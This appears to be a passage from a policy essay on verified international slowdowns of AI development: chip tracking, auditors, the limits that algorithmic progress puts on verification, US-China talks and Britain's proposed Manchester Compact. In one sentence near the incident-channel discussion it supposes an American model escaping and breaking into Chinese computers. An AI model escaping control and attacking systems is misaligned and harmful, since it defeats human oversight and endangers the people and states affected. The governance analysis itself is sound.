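The AI Futures Project recommends a slowdown instead. Its scenario, *AI 2040*, describes Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries move slowly towards superintelligence.

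The two governments would first have to find the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that most are in giant data centres, which are hard to hide, and that governments could trace the rest through the customer records of chip designers and manufacturers. By the plan's estimate, this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. Each country would then move its chips to licensed data centres, where the other country could send auditors.

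The auditors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Astral Codex Ten reports that technology to monitor this would take one to two years to prepare.

Better software makes all these checks less reliable. Suppose a leading training run uses 5% of the world's AI chips, and a secret project has hidden 0.5%, the plan's rough estimate of what China could hide. The secret project could match that run once software had become ten times as efficient. This would take about two years at the recent pace, with efficiency tripling each year, or about eleven weeks at ten times that pace.

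A limit on the size of training runs has the same weakness. If software efficiency grew ten times faster than it does now, a model that took 10^27 operations to train in January would take about 4 × 10^24 in July. To keep the same capability out of reach, governments would have to cut the limit by a factor of more than 200 in six months. An agreement on chips therefore also has to slow research on algorithms, even though inspectors can't count algorithms as they can chips, and researchers can memorize them.

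For this reason, the plan favors letting capabilities grow through more chips rather than better algorithms. It also calls for publishing most research so that outside experts can judge its safety. One member of the plan's team estimates that full openness about algorithms would let a secret project use about 38% of the progress made under the deal. If auditors worked in near-total isolation, a secret project could use only 7%, but outsiders would learn almost nothing about safety. These are rough guesses. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

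If the deal collapsed, having more chips would make a later takeoff faster. One member of the team puts the chance that the deal breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years at about 50%, or about 7% a year if the risk is constant. To address this, the plan would put America's new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China's in Canada, next to the United States. Neither country could defend its own centres, so if the deal failed, each would destroy the other's, and both would return to a smaller agreed stock of chips. This makes strategic sense, but it is hard to imagine Congress paying for it.

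A complete halt would be simpler to describe and would avoid building up all those chips. But a secret project would matter more under a halt, because 100,000 hidden chips might be enough to overtake a world that had stopped, even though they would gain the project little on an open industry that was still advancing.

Both plans would concentrate some power, since officials would decide who could use the most powerful computers. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of bad long-term rule as medium under both a halt and deterrence. But several governments would watch one another, which would make secret abuse harder than in a single national project.

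Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and nobody could verify compliance. Their objection works well against a bare promise, but much less well against an agreement with inspectors. Deterrence could support such an agreement, because a state caught with a hidden data centre would have to expect sabotage. Barnett and Scher ask how governments might move from threats to a verified deal.

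Neither plan could be ready within weeks. But inspectors can check that a data centre is off much more easily than they can check what it is computing, because a working one uses as much electricity as a city. If a takeoff had already begun, two governments that barely trusted each other could still switch off their largest data centres, let inspectors watch the power meters and negotiate the details afterwards. A secret project using a hidden 0.5% of the chips could do only limited damage during a three-month stop, unless it already had the leader's weights. The shutdown would immediately hurt the data centres' customers, though, so neither government could keep it up for long.

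### Where the talks stand

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI, but they have not agreed to slow its development. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two countries would meet by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The American statement uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, where the Chinese statement uses "AI".

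The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that in September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The talks were due to continue when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, around a summit on 18 and 19 November. On the eve of the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

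A warning channel is most useful for preventing the kind of escalation that deterrence could cause. If an American model escaped and broke into Chinese computers, a quick call could persuade Beijing that it was an accident. But the channel is for incidents, and a takeoff could begin without an incident.

Britain is aiming for a broader agreement. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that in September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered his country as an "honest broker" between the powers. Britain will chair the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law.

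On 30 November Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for what he calls the Manchester Compact:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
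- AI serves good purposes such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute has also told the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

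None of the four guardrails limits how capable a system may become or how fast. Independent checks would still be valuable, because inspectors who learned to assess a company's safety could later help verify a slowdown. The compact also needs the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs both to take part. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's reporting, describes American reservations, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable.

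If the G20 reaches an agreement at the end of 2027, effective compute will have grown about tenfold by then at recent rates. The technology to monitor a slowdown might be ready at about the same time if somebody pays for it now. In a takeoff that began in early 2027, governments could take over their own AI companies, sabotage foreign ones or switch off data centres in an emergency, but they would have no inspectors to check whether anyone else had stopped.
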